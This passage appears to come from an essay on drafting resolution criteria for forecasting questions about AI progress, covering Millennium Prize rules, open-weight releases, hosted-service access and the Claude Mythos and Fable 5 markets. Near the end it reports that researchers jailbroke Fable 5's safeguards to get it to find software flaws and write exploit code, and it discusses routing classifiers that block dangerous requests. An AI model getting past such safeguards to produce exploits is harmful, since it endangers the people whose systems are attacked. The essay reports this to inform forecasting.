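Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, said that he and Alpöge had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, partly using OpenAI's own coding tool. He said he asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on their sessions and got no answer. OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before its release, but it could not rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. A Lean check can confirm the mathematics, but not whether the pair's work contributed to OpenAI's result. It also can't confirm the 88 hours or the cost, which would matter if a question had a spending limit like the one in the AI Digest survey.

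Anyone can confirm the factors of a large number by multiplying them together, but few kinds of work can be checked so completely. At the hospital, an inspector can confirm that each breach on Tarn's list is real, but to confirm that the list is complete, somebody has to inspect the whole building again. A question that asks for "every breach" therefore can't be settled by checking the output alone, although a question that asks for ten breaches the inspectors had missed could be.

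### The Millennium Prize question

The Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow are two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of these problems by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median expert gave 60% for 2040. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30%, and another quarter gave more than 81%.

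The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, will resolve the question on "credible reports" by the Clay Institute that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. Help is substantial if most of a panel of five mathematicians agree that the AI's part was original and important and that people probably couldn't have produced it without the AI. If there are no credible reports, the answer is no.

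The criteria mention a report but not the prize. Dan Mayland, a professional forecaster who co-wrote Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, took them to require Clay's full approval process. He explains in the paper that he looked up the prize rules, found a two-year waiting period, and put his probability for 2027 at only 2%. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2030 forecast was about twice the medians of 20.4% for the experts and 20.5% for the panel's "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments. He suspected that the details of Clay's rules might have lowered the others' forecasts.

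His reading of the prize rules was correct. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a solution must first appear in a qualifying publication, normally a refereed journal. At least two years must then pass, during which mathematicians examine the solution and generally come to accept it. If Clay then thinks the solution merits detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts on the problem, who report "within a reasonable time". Clay decides on an award only after the committee reports.

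Even if a qualifying journal had published OpenAI's fluid proof on the day it was announced, the waiting period would last until September 8, 2028. For the Riemann proof, it would last until November 20, 2028 at the earliest. A question about winning the prize by the end of 2027 would resolve no for both, unless Clay changed its rules. Meeting the 2030 deadline is possible, but the schedule would be tight. If a journal published a readable version of the Riemann proof in June 2028, Clay would have about six months after the waiting period to finish its examination. In the only precedent, Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, Mayland counts seven years between publication and Clay's announcement that the proof had met the conditions.

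The panel's actual criteria are harder to apply. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (September 11, 2026) shared in the excitement that the fluid problem had "apparently been settled". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (December 4, 2026) calls the announcement of a "found and formally verified" proof of the Riemann hypothesis a moment of enormous historic significance. A resolver could treat that as a credible report that a solution exists, then ask the five mathematicians about Claude's contribution.

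Another resolver could reasonably refuse. Clay also wrote that reaching the "required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous, and its rules forbid it to recognize a solution's status on request. The looser reading seems closer to the question's words, because a report is not an award. But forecasters who followed Mayland were predicting a different event. He mentions the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. His 2% for 2027 would score 0.0004 if the question resolved no and 0.96, close to the worst possible, if the institute accepted Clay's statement as enough.

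Metaculus' version, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), requires the AI to work independently and its proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Before the proofs of 2026, the median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

| What the criteria require | Answer in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A proof found with AI that independent programs have checked | Yes, since November 2026 at the latest |
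| A credible report by Clay, with substantial help from AI | Arguable |
| An AI working independently, and a peer-reviewed journal | Still open, and the Riemann proof may never qualify |
| Clay's prize | Not yet, and for these two proofs impossible before September 2028 under the present rules |

Clay has defended its slow process by arguing that acceptance should come from understanding as well as correctness. Clay's acceptance may be the right event to track for a mathematician who wants to learn from the proof, but it was a poor choice for someone in 2025 who wanted to know how soon AI could solve such problems, because the 2% forecast for 2027 mostly reflected how long Clay takes to accept a proof.

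## Resolving on released code and model weights

A question writer who wants to exclude unreleased models such as Google's Minerva can require a release, often by using the words "open source". The phrase comes from ordinary software, where anyone with the source code can read, change and rebuild the program. An AI model has no single equivalent. Its developer writes code to prepare the data and run the training, which produces the weights, and can publish some of these and keep the rest.

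Suppose Tarn published its weights and the code that runs them. An architect could then check drawings on her own machines and train the model further on buildings she knows. Without Tarn's training code and data, she couldn't repeat the original training or find out which hospitals the model had learned from. Tarn's license might also forbid her to charge clients for the work, even though she had the files to do it.

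The Open Source Initiative (2024), a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, released a definition of open-source AI on October 28, 2024. Under this definition, people must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. The developer must therefore supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". Weights published without that code and information are usually called "open weights".

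Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* lets developers describe some of the training data instead of publishing it. Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, objects that this makes no sense, because data is how a neural network gets programmed and is therefore the source code. The Initiative argues that people don't necessarily need the original data to modify a trained model, and that requiring all of it would rule out open source AI in fields such as medicine, where the law often forbids sharing data. Schneier's standard suits a question about whether outsiders can repeat the training exactly, although the Initiative notes that even a model's creators find that hard. The dispute doesn't affect a question about whether outsiders can run the model.

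Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, meets some of these requirements and fails others.

| Part | What an outsider can do with it | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model or train it further | Published on October 29, 2026 |
| Code that runs the model | Use the weights without writing new software | Freely available programs can run it |
| Training code | Repeat or change the training | Not in the release |
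| Training data, or a full description | Look for leaked test questions, or build an equivalent model | Not in the release |
| License | Use and share the model without asking | Yes for most users, but not for companies that sell access to hosted models |

According to *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026), a company that sells such access needs a separate license from Mistral for any commercial use. That restriction alone means the model fails the requirement of use "for any purpose". The training data is missing because Mistral's general policy is to keep its datasets and training logic private, according to a company statement quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*. The previous model, Large 3, had a standard open-source license (Apache 2.0), but the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* found no information about its training data either.

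A question can't rely on the Open Source Initiative to decide whether a model is open source, because the organization doesn't review individual systems. When volunteers tested its definition of open source AI, the models OLMo and Pythia passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. The Open Source Initiative says these results are not certifications, so someone else would have to apply the definition.

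### What forecasting sites mean by "open source"

Most question writers want a much looser standard. Accrue's *Will OpenAI release an open source model in 2025?* requires only that OpenAI publish the weights of a reasoning model, or of a language model as advanced as GPT-3. OpenAI did so in August 2025 with two models called gpt-oss. It didn't release the training data, so a forecaster who read only the title and had the Initiative's definition in mind would have expected the question to resolve no. A Manifold market on how far open models will trail closed ones in 2027 avoids this misreading by defining "open-source" as available for download, with a note that "open weight" would be the correct term.

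Release requirements cause trouble when their terms are undefined. Manifold's *Will an open source model beat GPT-4 in 2024?* required a "codebase freely available to the public". One trader thought the answer was almost certainly yes if Meta's Llama models counted. Another pointed to the codebase requirement and said the market's creator appeared to be inactive. Meta had published the code that runs Llama but not the code that trained it, and "codebase" could mean either.

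A trader on Manifold's *Will any open-source model achieve GPT-4 level performance on MMLU through 2024?* asked whether a model would count if hackers stole it and posted it online, or if its license allowed only research. The answer should depend on what the forecast is for. An official worried about misuse should count the stolen model, because anyone can run it. The owner of an inspection company should count neither, because he couldn't legally use either model in the inspections he sells.

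### Running the model yourself

On September 5, 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the writing-software company HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as the world's best open-source model. He had adapted it from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and he reported a score of 89.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. He published the weights, and within days the independent testing company Artificial Analysis reported that the published weights scored lower on MMLU than Llama 3.1 70B.

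Shumer blamed a faulty upload. Artificial Analysis got better results from a private hosted version, but it couldn't establish which model was answering. In October Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, published code for rerunning the tests. Most of the scores he reported were close to the originals, but he said a bug had inflated the mathematics results. On MATH, the benchmark from Steinhardt's forecasts, the score fell from 79.7% to about 71%.

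A question that accepted Shumer's table would have resolved yes on the day of the announcement. Requiring public weights as well would not have helped, because he had published weights too. The criteria needed to require that an outsider reproduce the announced score using the files that the public can download.

A developer's score can be real but come from a different version of the model than the one it released. When Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025, it advertised a rating that put the model second on LMArena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two unnamed models. Meta had earned that rating with an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation, as its announcement disclosed, and not with the version that people could download. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and added the public version to its ranking, where it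 came 32nd. A question on whether a model with released weights would reach the top five could have resolved yes or no within the same week, depending on whether the resolver noticed the difference.

Two versions of a model can also differ because the developer kept working on it. Mistral opened a hosted preview of Large 4 on October 6, 2026, then trained the model for three more weeks before releasing the weights. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, Mistral reports 28% for the preview and 41% for the released model. Someone who used the released weights in November to measure what was available to users on October 6 would have overestimated the score by 13 percentage points.

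Once people have downloaded weights, however, the developer can't change their copies. Mistral deprecated its hosted Large 3 on October 31, 2026, but anyone who saved the files can still run the same model. This helps a resolver when evidence arrives late. If Tarn had published its weights on December 20, 2027, an institute could test those files the following March and learn what the model could do before the January 1 deadline. But a success in March might depend on a scaffold that somebody wrote in February. The model would then have existed before the deadline but the complete system would not, so the criteria should specify which one counts.

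### Looking for leaked answers

A model trained on a benchmark's questions can score well from memory, a problem known as contamination. Released weights allow a test for contamination that many hosted services don't. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, and someone with the weights can calculate it. If a benchmark lists its questions in an arbitrary order, a model that wasn't trained on the list should not tend to assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. When the published order is compared with 99 shuffled ones, it would get the highest probability by chance only once in a hundred times.

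This test can miss a model trained on reworded questions. A trader in the MMLU market pointed out that a small model had "technically" already reached GPT-4's score through contamination. The research group LMSYS had trained it on rephrased test questions to show how easily this could happen. An outsider with the training data could search for such questions directly. Liesenfeld (2025), discussing Mistral Large 3, argues that "true performance evaluation" is impossible without documented data. That is too strong, because a tester can always write new questions, but it is a fair warning about scores on old, public benchmarks.

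Releasing a model's weights helps settle a question only if someone runs the right test. Manifold's *Will Meta release an open source language model that outperforms GPT-4* required Meta's model to beat GPT-4 on three named benchmarks. Meta gave no score for Llama 3.1 405B on one of them, HellaSwag, and the market's creator left that benchmark out because of possible contamination. On MMLU, Llama scored 88.6% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, but GPT-4 was given a few solved examples before each question, while Llama was given none and wrote out its reasoning. Anyone with enough hardware could have repeated the test under GPT-4's conditions. The creator resolved the market yes on the available scores, and also cited Llama's higher rating on LMArena's leaderboard.

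A benchmark can also be private while the models are public. Amazon (2026) published the weights of its model Ergo on December 1 and reported that Ergo solved 65.4% of programming tasks drawn from Amazon's own businesses, against 58.6% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model with released weights. Amazon kept the tasks out of Ergo's training data. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Amazon Ergo* that Kimi K3.1 Pro leads Ergo by 47 points to 38 on Artificial Analysis's index. Both results can be right because the tests differ, but outsiders who download both models can't repeat Amazon's comparison without its tasks.

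Not everyone who is allowed to run a model can afford to. The standard version of Mistral Large 4 needs eight Nvidia B300 processors, which are built for data centers, so Cornelißen concludes that most teams would need a data center or a hosting company. For a model of this size, "anyone can check" means that many independent organizations can check.

### AlphaFold 3

On May 8, 2024, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published a paper in *Nature* on AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes that proteins form together with other molecules, including possible drugs. The same day, they opened a free server for non-commercial research. The server allowed only a few predictions a day and offered only a short list of small molecules, so chemists couldn't use it to test their own new drugs.

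The paper outlined the method but did not include the code, although *Nature* normally expects researchers to share code that is central to their findings. Hundreds of scientists signed an open letter complaining that they could not build on the results or check them properly. Within days, Google DeepMind promised to release the code and weights for academic use within six months. It published the code on November 11, 2024. Academics could apply for the weights, which Google granted only for non-commercial use.

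Suppose three people had asked about Google DeepMind's next protein model in April 2024, each with a different evidence standard.

| Question | Before July 1, 2024 | Before January 1, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Will a journal publish a paper showing that it beats existing methods at predicting how drugs bind to proteins? | Yes | Yes |
| Will outside researchers be able to run it on their own computers? | No | Yes, if approved academics are enough |
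| Will anyone be able to download it and use it for any purpose? | No | No |

To settle the second question, a resolver would have to decide whether Google had released the model publicly or only given limited access to it. The code was public in November, but it can't make useful predictions without the weights, and Google chose who received those.

The third question would also have been a poor guide to what a drug company could soon do. On November 17, 2024, MIT researchers released Boltz-1, which they reported to be about as accurate as AlphaFold 3, with its weights and training code licensed for commercial use. If the question had covered any model of similar accuracy, it could have resolved yes six days after Google's restricted release. A question about when a capability will spread should therefore not depend on one developer's model.

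### The frontier as a moving target

In October 2023, RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) asked Metaculus forecasters about several years in *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1*. The question resolved no for 2024 and yes for 2025. Before the 2025 resolution, the Metaculus forecast was only 15% for that year, 25% for 2026 and 30% for 2028.

Forecasters were far more confident about a question with a fixed standard. Metaculus' *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable* (2023) asked whether a model as good as the original GPT-4 would be widely available for download before January 1, 2025. The forecast reached 99%, and the question resolved yes. A "frontier" model, by contrast, has to keep up with the best closed models, which keep improving.

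Whether a model with released weights has reached the frontier can depend on how the question defines "frontier". On December 26, 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its model V3 and reported results comparable to those of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which was stronger at difficult mathematics, had by then been fully available to subscribers for three weeks. On January 1, 2025, V3 therefore qualified if "frontier" meant roughly level with the leading general-purpose models, but not if it meant level with the best model of any sort.

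By November 2025, Metaculus had annulled the part of the question about January 1, 2026. Because it did so before that date, the reason can't have been a failure to establish which models existed on the day, and was more likely a problem with the question itself. A record of open models' progress should leave 2026 blank rather than count it as a no, because the annulment isn't evidence that they had fallen behind.

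### Ability or willingness to publish

The main objection to requiring released weights is that the answer then depends on what developers choose to publish as well as on what AI can do. FrontierCode 2.0 is a benchmark that tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's changes. At the end of October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% on it, and the best model with released weights, Mistral Large 4, scored 19.7%. The question "Will an AI score 40% on FrontierCode 2.0 by November 1, 2026?" would have resolved yes, but adding "with released weights" would have changed the answer to no. Anthropic could have changed it back to yes by publishing the weights of Claude Opus 5.5, without any technical progress.

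Closed models usually stay about six months ahead of open ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, and safety concerns can make developers less willing to publish as models improve. In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is just not wise" (quoted in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026). Developers still disagree. Cornelißen reports that Mistral noticed during the preview that Large 4 could make attacks on other people's systems easier, but published the weights and plans to strengthen the safeguards over the following months. People who run the model privately will get the stronger safeguards only if they download a newer version.

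The reply is that only a release lets everyone check a score. Outsiders could dispute Shumer's scores within days because they had the files. With a private model, they have to trust the developer or a tester it has given access. But weights don't settle every dispute about a score. Even if the traders who argued over o3-mini had been able to download the model, they couldn't have reproduced the company's score without OpenAI's scaffold.

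The objection does not apply to the official who fears misuse, because a developer's willingness to publish is part of the risk. Requiring a release also makes sense when a little-known developer announces a surprising score, has much to gain from it, and offers no output that outsiders could check.

The objection is decisive for the researcher who wants to know how fast AI is improving. Outsiders can often check a result without the weights, as they did with the Riemann proof. Inspectors could test Tarn's private fire-safety system in May 2027, well before anyone could download the weights, using the plans of three hospitals that they had kept from Tarn until that day.

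## Resolving on hosted services

A hosted service lets an architect try Tarn's model on her own drawings without having the weights or a data center to run them in. Many questions about AI releases are therefore about when a service will open. A resolver can usually find the date, because companies announce their launches and anyone can try to log in. Resolution is difficult when a service is open to only some people or closes after opening.

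### What "publicly accessible" requires

Polymarket has reused much of the same rule for AI releases since at least 2025. For a market on OpenAI's GPT-5 that ended in August 2025, the model had to be "launched and publicly accessible, including via open beta or open rolling waitlist signups", according to Polymarket Explorer, a website that reproduces Polymarket's rules and trades. A beta is a version that a developer offers for testing before finishing the product. Closed betas and other private access did not count. OpenAI also had to announce that the public could use the model, and the model had to be called GPT-5 or be recognized as the successor to GPT-4.

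Later markets added clauses about labels on the developer's website. Each clause settles a doubt that a resolver could otherwise have about Tarn's launch.

| Clause | Doubt it removes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An open beta counts | Whether an unfinished product can be a release | Tarn's public service carries the label "beta" for two years |
| An open rolling waitlist counts | Whether everyone must get in on the first day | Anyone can join Tarn's queue, and Tarn admits 500 people a day |
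| Private access does not count | Whether use by chosen outsiders is a release | Tarn gives twenty architecture firms access under contract |
| The developer must announce public access | Whether a leak or an accident is a release | A programmer finds a working link that Tarn has never mentioned |
| A working model labeled on the official site counts as announced | Whether Tarn has to issue a press release | Tarn adds the model to its menu and says nothing |
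| Placeholder text and labeling errors do not count | Whether a name on the site is enough | The menu lists the model, but choosing it gives an error |
| The name must match | Whether a related product will do | Tarn launches a smaller model first |

Under the waitlist clause, a question can resolve yes well before most customers have access. If 90,000 people join Tarn's queue on the first day, the last of them will wait six months. That is acceptable for a question about when Tarn launches, but the owner of the inspection company could be near the back of the queue and wait almost that long to use it.

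The name clause caused a dispute over a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to Polymarket Explorer, a market on whether DeepSeek would release its next main model, V4, by March 15, 2026 had no rule about previews, but the rules for March 21 excluded "experimental or preview releases" that were "not positioned as the new V flagship model", and gave "V4-Preview" as an example. On April 24 DeepSeek released a model called DeepSeek-V4 Preview. Coinlive reported three rounds of disputes over whether V4 had come out that day.

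The better reading is that V4-Preview counted if DeepSeek presented it as its new flagship. The model's name appears in the list of exclusions, which could support a no, but the exclusion covers only previews that DeepSeek does not present as its new flagship. That condition would be pointless if every preview failed. The question was still poorly drafted, because the access clause accepts an open beta while the name clause seems to reject a preview, and the same product can be called either.

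### How the Claude Mythos markets settled

On March 26, 2026, a data leak revealed an unreleased Anthropic model called Claude Mythos. In April, through a program named Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a version called Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of companies that defend computer systems or supply critical software. Polymarket ran a market on when the general public would get the model. Traders put the chance of a release by June 30 at 11% in a spring snapshot of Polymarket's *Claude Mythos released by…?* and at 35% in late May, according to Polymarket Explorer. Outside companies already had the model both times, so the uncertainty was about whether Anthropic would open it to everyone.

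On June 9 Anthropic launched a newer model as Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards against misuse. The public could now use a model from the Mythos family, though not one named Mythos.

According to Orrery's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 9, 2026?* (2026), the market with a June 9 deadline counted any model that Anthropic officially described as "Mythos-class". This rule was easy to apply because Anthropic's launch post used that phrase for Fable 5, and the market resolved yes.

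Polymarket Explorer's *Claude Mythos released by…?* gives a narrower wording, which required a model named "Claude Mythos" or one that Anthropic or a consensus of credible reporting confirmed to be the leaked model. The market with a June 15 deadline used this version. Fable 5 didn't have that name, and it probably wasn't the leaked model, since Anthropic called Mythos 5 an upgrade to Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 met the name requirement, but only partners could use it. On a literal reading, neither launch was enough for a yes, yet yes shares traded at 99.9 cents after Fable 5 came out, according to Polymarket Explorer.

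The traders were probably right about how voters would view a dispute. According to Polymarket Guide, voters follow a market's clear intent over a strict literal reading. For example, when MicroStrategy changed its name to Strategy, both names counted as the same company in the market. Most people who asked about Claude Mythos presumably wanted to know when the public would get a model of that standard. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, described the launch in those terms.

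But according to Polymarket's help page, a market's title only describes it, while the rules define how it resolves. Someone who relied on that page could reasonably have bought "No". A literal reading would also have better served a trader who wanted to know when the public would get Mythos's hacking ability, because Fable 5's safeguards were meant to withhold it.

Manifold's *Claude Fable released by June 17?* would resolve yes if the model became available to the general public, to software developers, or through a major cloud company's catalog. It resolved yes on June 9. Shortly before, one trader had estimated the chance at 97%, partly because any one of the three would do. The catalog option was a weakness because people had spotted a "claude-fable-5" entry on Microsoft's cloud service before the launch, and a careless resolver might have counted it as a release. Polymarket's clause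 on placeholder text is meant to prevent that mistake.

Polymarket's next question asked when Anthropic would release another "Mythos-class" model to the public, according to Polymarket Explorer. This wording avoids guessing a product's name, but it lets Anthropic decide which models belong to the class. Anthropic defines the class only as a tier above its Opus models in capability. The company could give the label to a modest improvement, or release a much stronger model under a different label. A question meant to track capability would be better if it also named a benchmark score.

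### The suspension of Fable 5

Fable 5 was available to the public for three days. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a US government order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on June 12 to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

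On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5's return to a set of US organizations, numbering more than 100 according to 9to5Mac (2026). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 reopened to users worldwide on July 1.

The market on Fable 5's first release stayed resolved as yes, because the release did happen. New markets covered its return. For one of them to resolve yes, Anthropic had to restore public access in the United States, and private access again did not count. A service that refused customers because of their nationality would have counted, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?*. This rule was sensible because the order covered only foreign nationals, so Anthropic might have reopened Fable 5 with a passport check. Without it, traders would then have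 argued about whether a service closed to foreigners was open to the public.

Another market, Polymarket's *Claude Mythos 5 access restored by…?*, required far less. Anthropic had to restore the model to "at least one US partner or client" that had lost it. When the market opened on June 17, the page showed a 16% chance of this happening by June 22 and 24% by June 30, but nobody had traded yet, so these figures are weak evidence of what people believed.

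| Question | Deadline | What had happened by then | Answer under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the public got a Mythos-class model? | June 9 | Fable 5 opened that day | Yes |
| Has one US partner got Mythos 5 back? | June 22 | Both models were still offline | No |
| Has one US partner got Mythos 5 back? | June 30 | Anthropic had restored it to some US organizations | Yes |
| Has the US public got Fable 5 back? | June 30 | Anthropic had announced its return for the next day | No |
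| Has one US partner got Mythos 5 back? | July 17 | Partners had it by June 30 | Yes |

With the same June 30 deadline, the partner question resolves yes and the public question resolves no. Orrery's *Will Claude Mythos 5 be restored for US customers by July 17?* (2026) shows that the version with a July 17 deadline had already resolved yes by July 1. Orrery also reports that a market on Fable 5's return by early July rose 75 cents in a day to 99 cents on July 1. Traders had therefore put the chance of a public return at about 24% a day earlier, when the government had already cleared Mythos 5 for selected organizations.

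The partner question also contained a factual mistake. Its rules listed Mythos 5 as the model Anthropic had given partners in April, but they had received Mythos Preview. Anthropic said that the order did not affect its other models, which would include Mythos Preview, so someone who thought the question was about April's model could have argued that the partners had never lost access. This argument should have failed because the rules required Mythos 5 to return, but a correct date would have ruled it out.

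A news report could also have misled a resolver. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reported that Fable 5 had returned on June 18 with nationality checks, then corrected the story because both models were still offline on June 22. Polymarket's rules prioritized official information from Anthropic but also accepted a consensus of credible reporting. For a hosted service, the developer's status page and an attempt to log in are better evidence than a news story.

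A release can be brief, so people who need to rely on a service should ask whether it will be available on a given date or throughout a given period. The question "Will the public be able to use Fable 5 on June 20?" would have resolved no, even though Fable 5 had launched eleven days earlier. If a question had required 30 days of uninterrupted public access, the interruption would have delayed the earliest possible yes from early July to the end of the month. The inspection company's owner would want a condition like that before hiring fewer trainees.

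Government decisions now affect more than one company's launch dates. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A forecast of when a model will reach the public therefore has to include the chance that officials will delay it.

### What outsiders can learn from a service

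A major advantage of a hosted service over a demonstration is that outsiders choose the tasks. At launch, Anthropic published praise from customers with early access. One of them, the payments company Stripe, reported that Fable 5 had changed a program of 50 million lines in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months. That is useful evidence, but Anthropic chose which customers got early access and which comments to publish. Once the service opened, customers could publish less flattering results without asking Anthropic.

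Testing is often affordable. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word. Suppose a fire-safety institute wants to test the model on 200 sets of hospital drawings that the developer has never seen, and each set takes 500,000 tokens to read and 20,000 to answer. The institute would pay $1,000 for reading and $200 for answering, or $1,200 in total.

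The inspection company's owner can also compare a listed price with an inspector's wages, which he couldn't do with Tarn's video. The price doesn't prove that the service is cheap to run, because a developer may sell at a loss to win customers.

Outsiders can see a hosted service's answers but not the model that produces them, which was the difficulty Artificial Analysis had with the hosted Reflection 70B. A developer can also replace or adjust the model at any time.

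The Fable 5 service changed between its two periods of public access. The version that returned on July 1 had a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic warned that the classifier would block harmless requests more often during routine programming. Someone who repeated a June test in July might therefore have got a lower score from a service with the same name, even if the underlying model had not changed.

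Anthropic announced this change, but a developer could make a similar one without telling anyone, and outsiders could miss it because scores vary by chance. If a system gets 75% of 200 randomly chosen tasks right, the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or about 3 percentage points. A fall from 75% to 72% on a new set of 200 tasks would therefore be weak evidence of a change. A tester can reduce this problem by using the same tasks each time. A forecasting question is safer if it requires the tester to run the test before the deadline and keep the system's answers, because nobody can later run the service as it was.

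### When a service blocks what its model can do

At launch, Fable 5 sent requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, when its classifiers detected work on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy Claude's abilities into a rival model. Users received a notice each time. According to Anthropic, this affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

The average hides large differences between subjects. Suppose Fable 5 would solve 80% of the tasks on any benchmark and Opus 4.8 would solve 50%. If the service sends 5% of a programming benchmark's tasks to Opus 4.8, the expected score is 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 50%, or 78.5%. If it sends 90% of a biology benchmark's tasks there, the expected score falls to 53%. A resolver who knew only that the tests used "Fable 5" would conclude that the model was poor at biology.

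Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, which matters for designing gene therapies. Its Mythos-class models did better than specialized protein models, without any training for the task. This result would not clearly settle a question on whether "a publicly available AI model" would beat the specialized models at this task by June 30. The model that beat them was underneath Fable 5, a public service, but Fable 5 sent most biology requests to Opus 4.8, so a member of the public who set it the same task would probably have received an answer from Opus 4.8.

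When a hosted service blocks something its model can do, the resolution criteria can settle whether that ability counts by saying whether an ordinary customer must be able to get the result. A blocked ability is of no use to a biologist deciding whether to buy the service. But a hospital's head of security should want the question to resolve yes if Tarn's model can work out where a fire would spread fastest and only a classifier keeps an arsonist from getting the answer, because someone might find a way around the classifier.

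Criteria about misuse should specify whether results obtained with a *jailbreak*, a way around the safeguards, count. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same flaws and that all eight models it tested could write the same exploit. If so, the jailbreak revealed no ability special to Mythos, and a resolver shouldn't take it as proof that the public could now reach Mythos's hacking ability. The comparison is Anthropic's own, but the reasoning is sound. To show that the public can reach a blocked ability, a tester must get the service to do something that weaker public models can't.

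### Leaderboards that ignore availability

Some questions avoid the problem of access by resolving on a score alone. One Polymarket question was about the score of the first Claude Mythos model on the coding leaderboard of Arena, the voting website formerly called LMArena. According to Polymarket Explorer's *Claude Mythos*, whether the public could otherwise use the model was "irrelevant". The resolver had to read the score at noon Eastern Time on the day after the model first appeared.

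Counting models before their public release suits a researcher who wants to compare them without waiting for companies to launch them. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index while only selected users had access to it. That day, a question about which company had the top-ranked model on the index would have resolved for Google, while a question about whether the public could use Gemini 4 Carbon would have resolved no. An employer who took the first answer to mean that he could buy the model would have been mistaken.

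Leaderboard questions still depend on someone submitting the model. Under the rules for the Mythos question, the answer was no if no qualifying model appeared on the leaderboard by the end of 2026, so a no could mean either that the model had scored badly or that nobody had listed it. A better rule would annul the question if the model never appeared, because forecasters could then forecast only the score.

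The rank also applies only to a particular version at a particular time. Polymarket Explorer's *Will DeepSeek have the best AI model at the end of April* defines "best" as the highest Arena score at noon on April 30. The ranked version may differ from the released one, as it did with Llama 4 Maverick. If the asker cares about what customers can get, the criteria should require the ranked version itself to be on sale.

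### Choosing who must have access

"Publicly accessible" can mean several things, but a question writer can choose a clearer test. Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5 would have passed the three most useful tests at different times.

| Test | When a Mythos-class model passed | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may sign up and use it without paying | Doubtful even on June 9, because Anthropic's launch terms listed only paid plans and pay-per-use access | Someone forecasting how widely people will use the model |
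| Any paying customer may use it | June 9, then not from June 12 until July 1 | The owner of the inspection company |
| Someone unaffiliated with the developer has run it | April, if Project Glasswing's partners count as unaffiliated | A researcher who wants more than the developer's word |

The first test needs to define "anyone", because hardly any service accepts everyone. A developer may refuse people below a certain age or in certain countries. Manifold's *On what DAY will Gemini 3 be released?* (2025) was less strict and required only that "some members of the general public" have access, not just private testers. This rule is easy to apply, but a launch in one small country would satisfy it.

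The second test should specify the customer and the price. When Fable 5 opened, subscribers could use it at no extra cost, but Anthropic planned to charge separately from June 23, so "available to subscribers" would have been ambiguous after that date. Anthropic also required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. A hospital that forbids outside companies to store its drawings couldn't have used the service, so a question written for hospitals should require terms they can accept.

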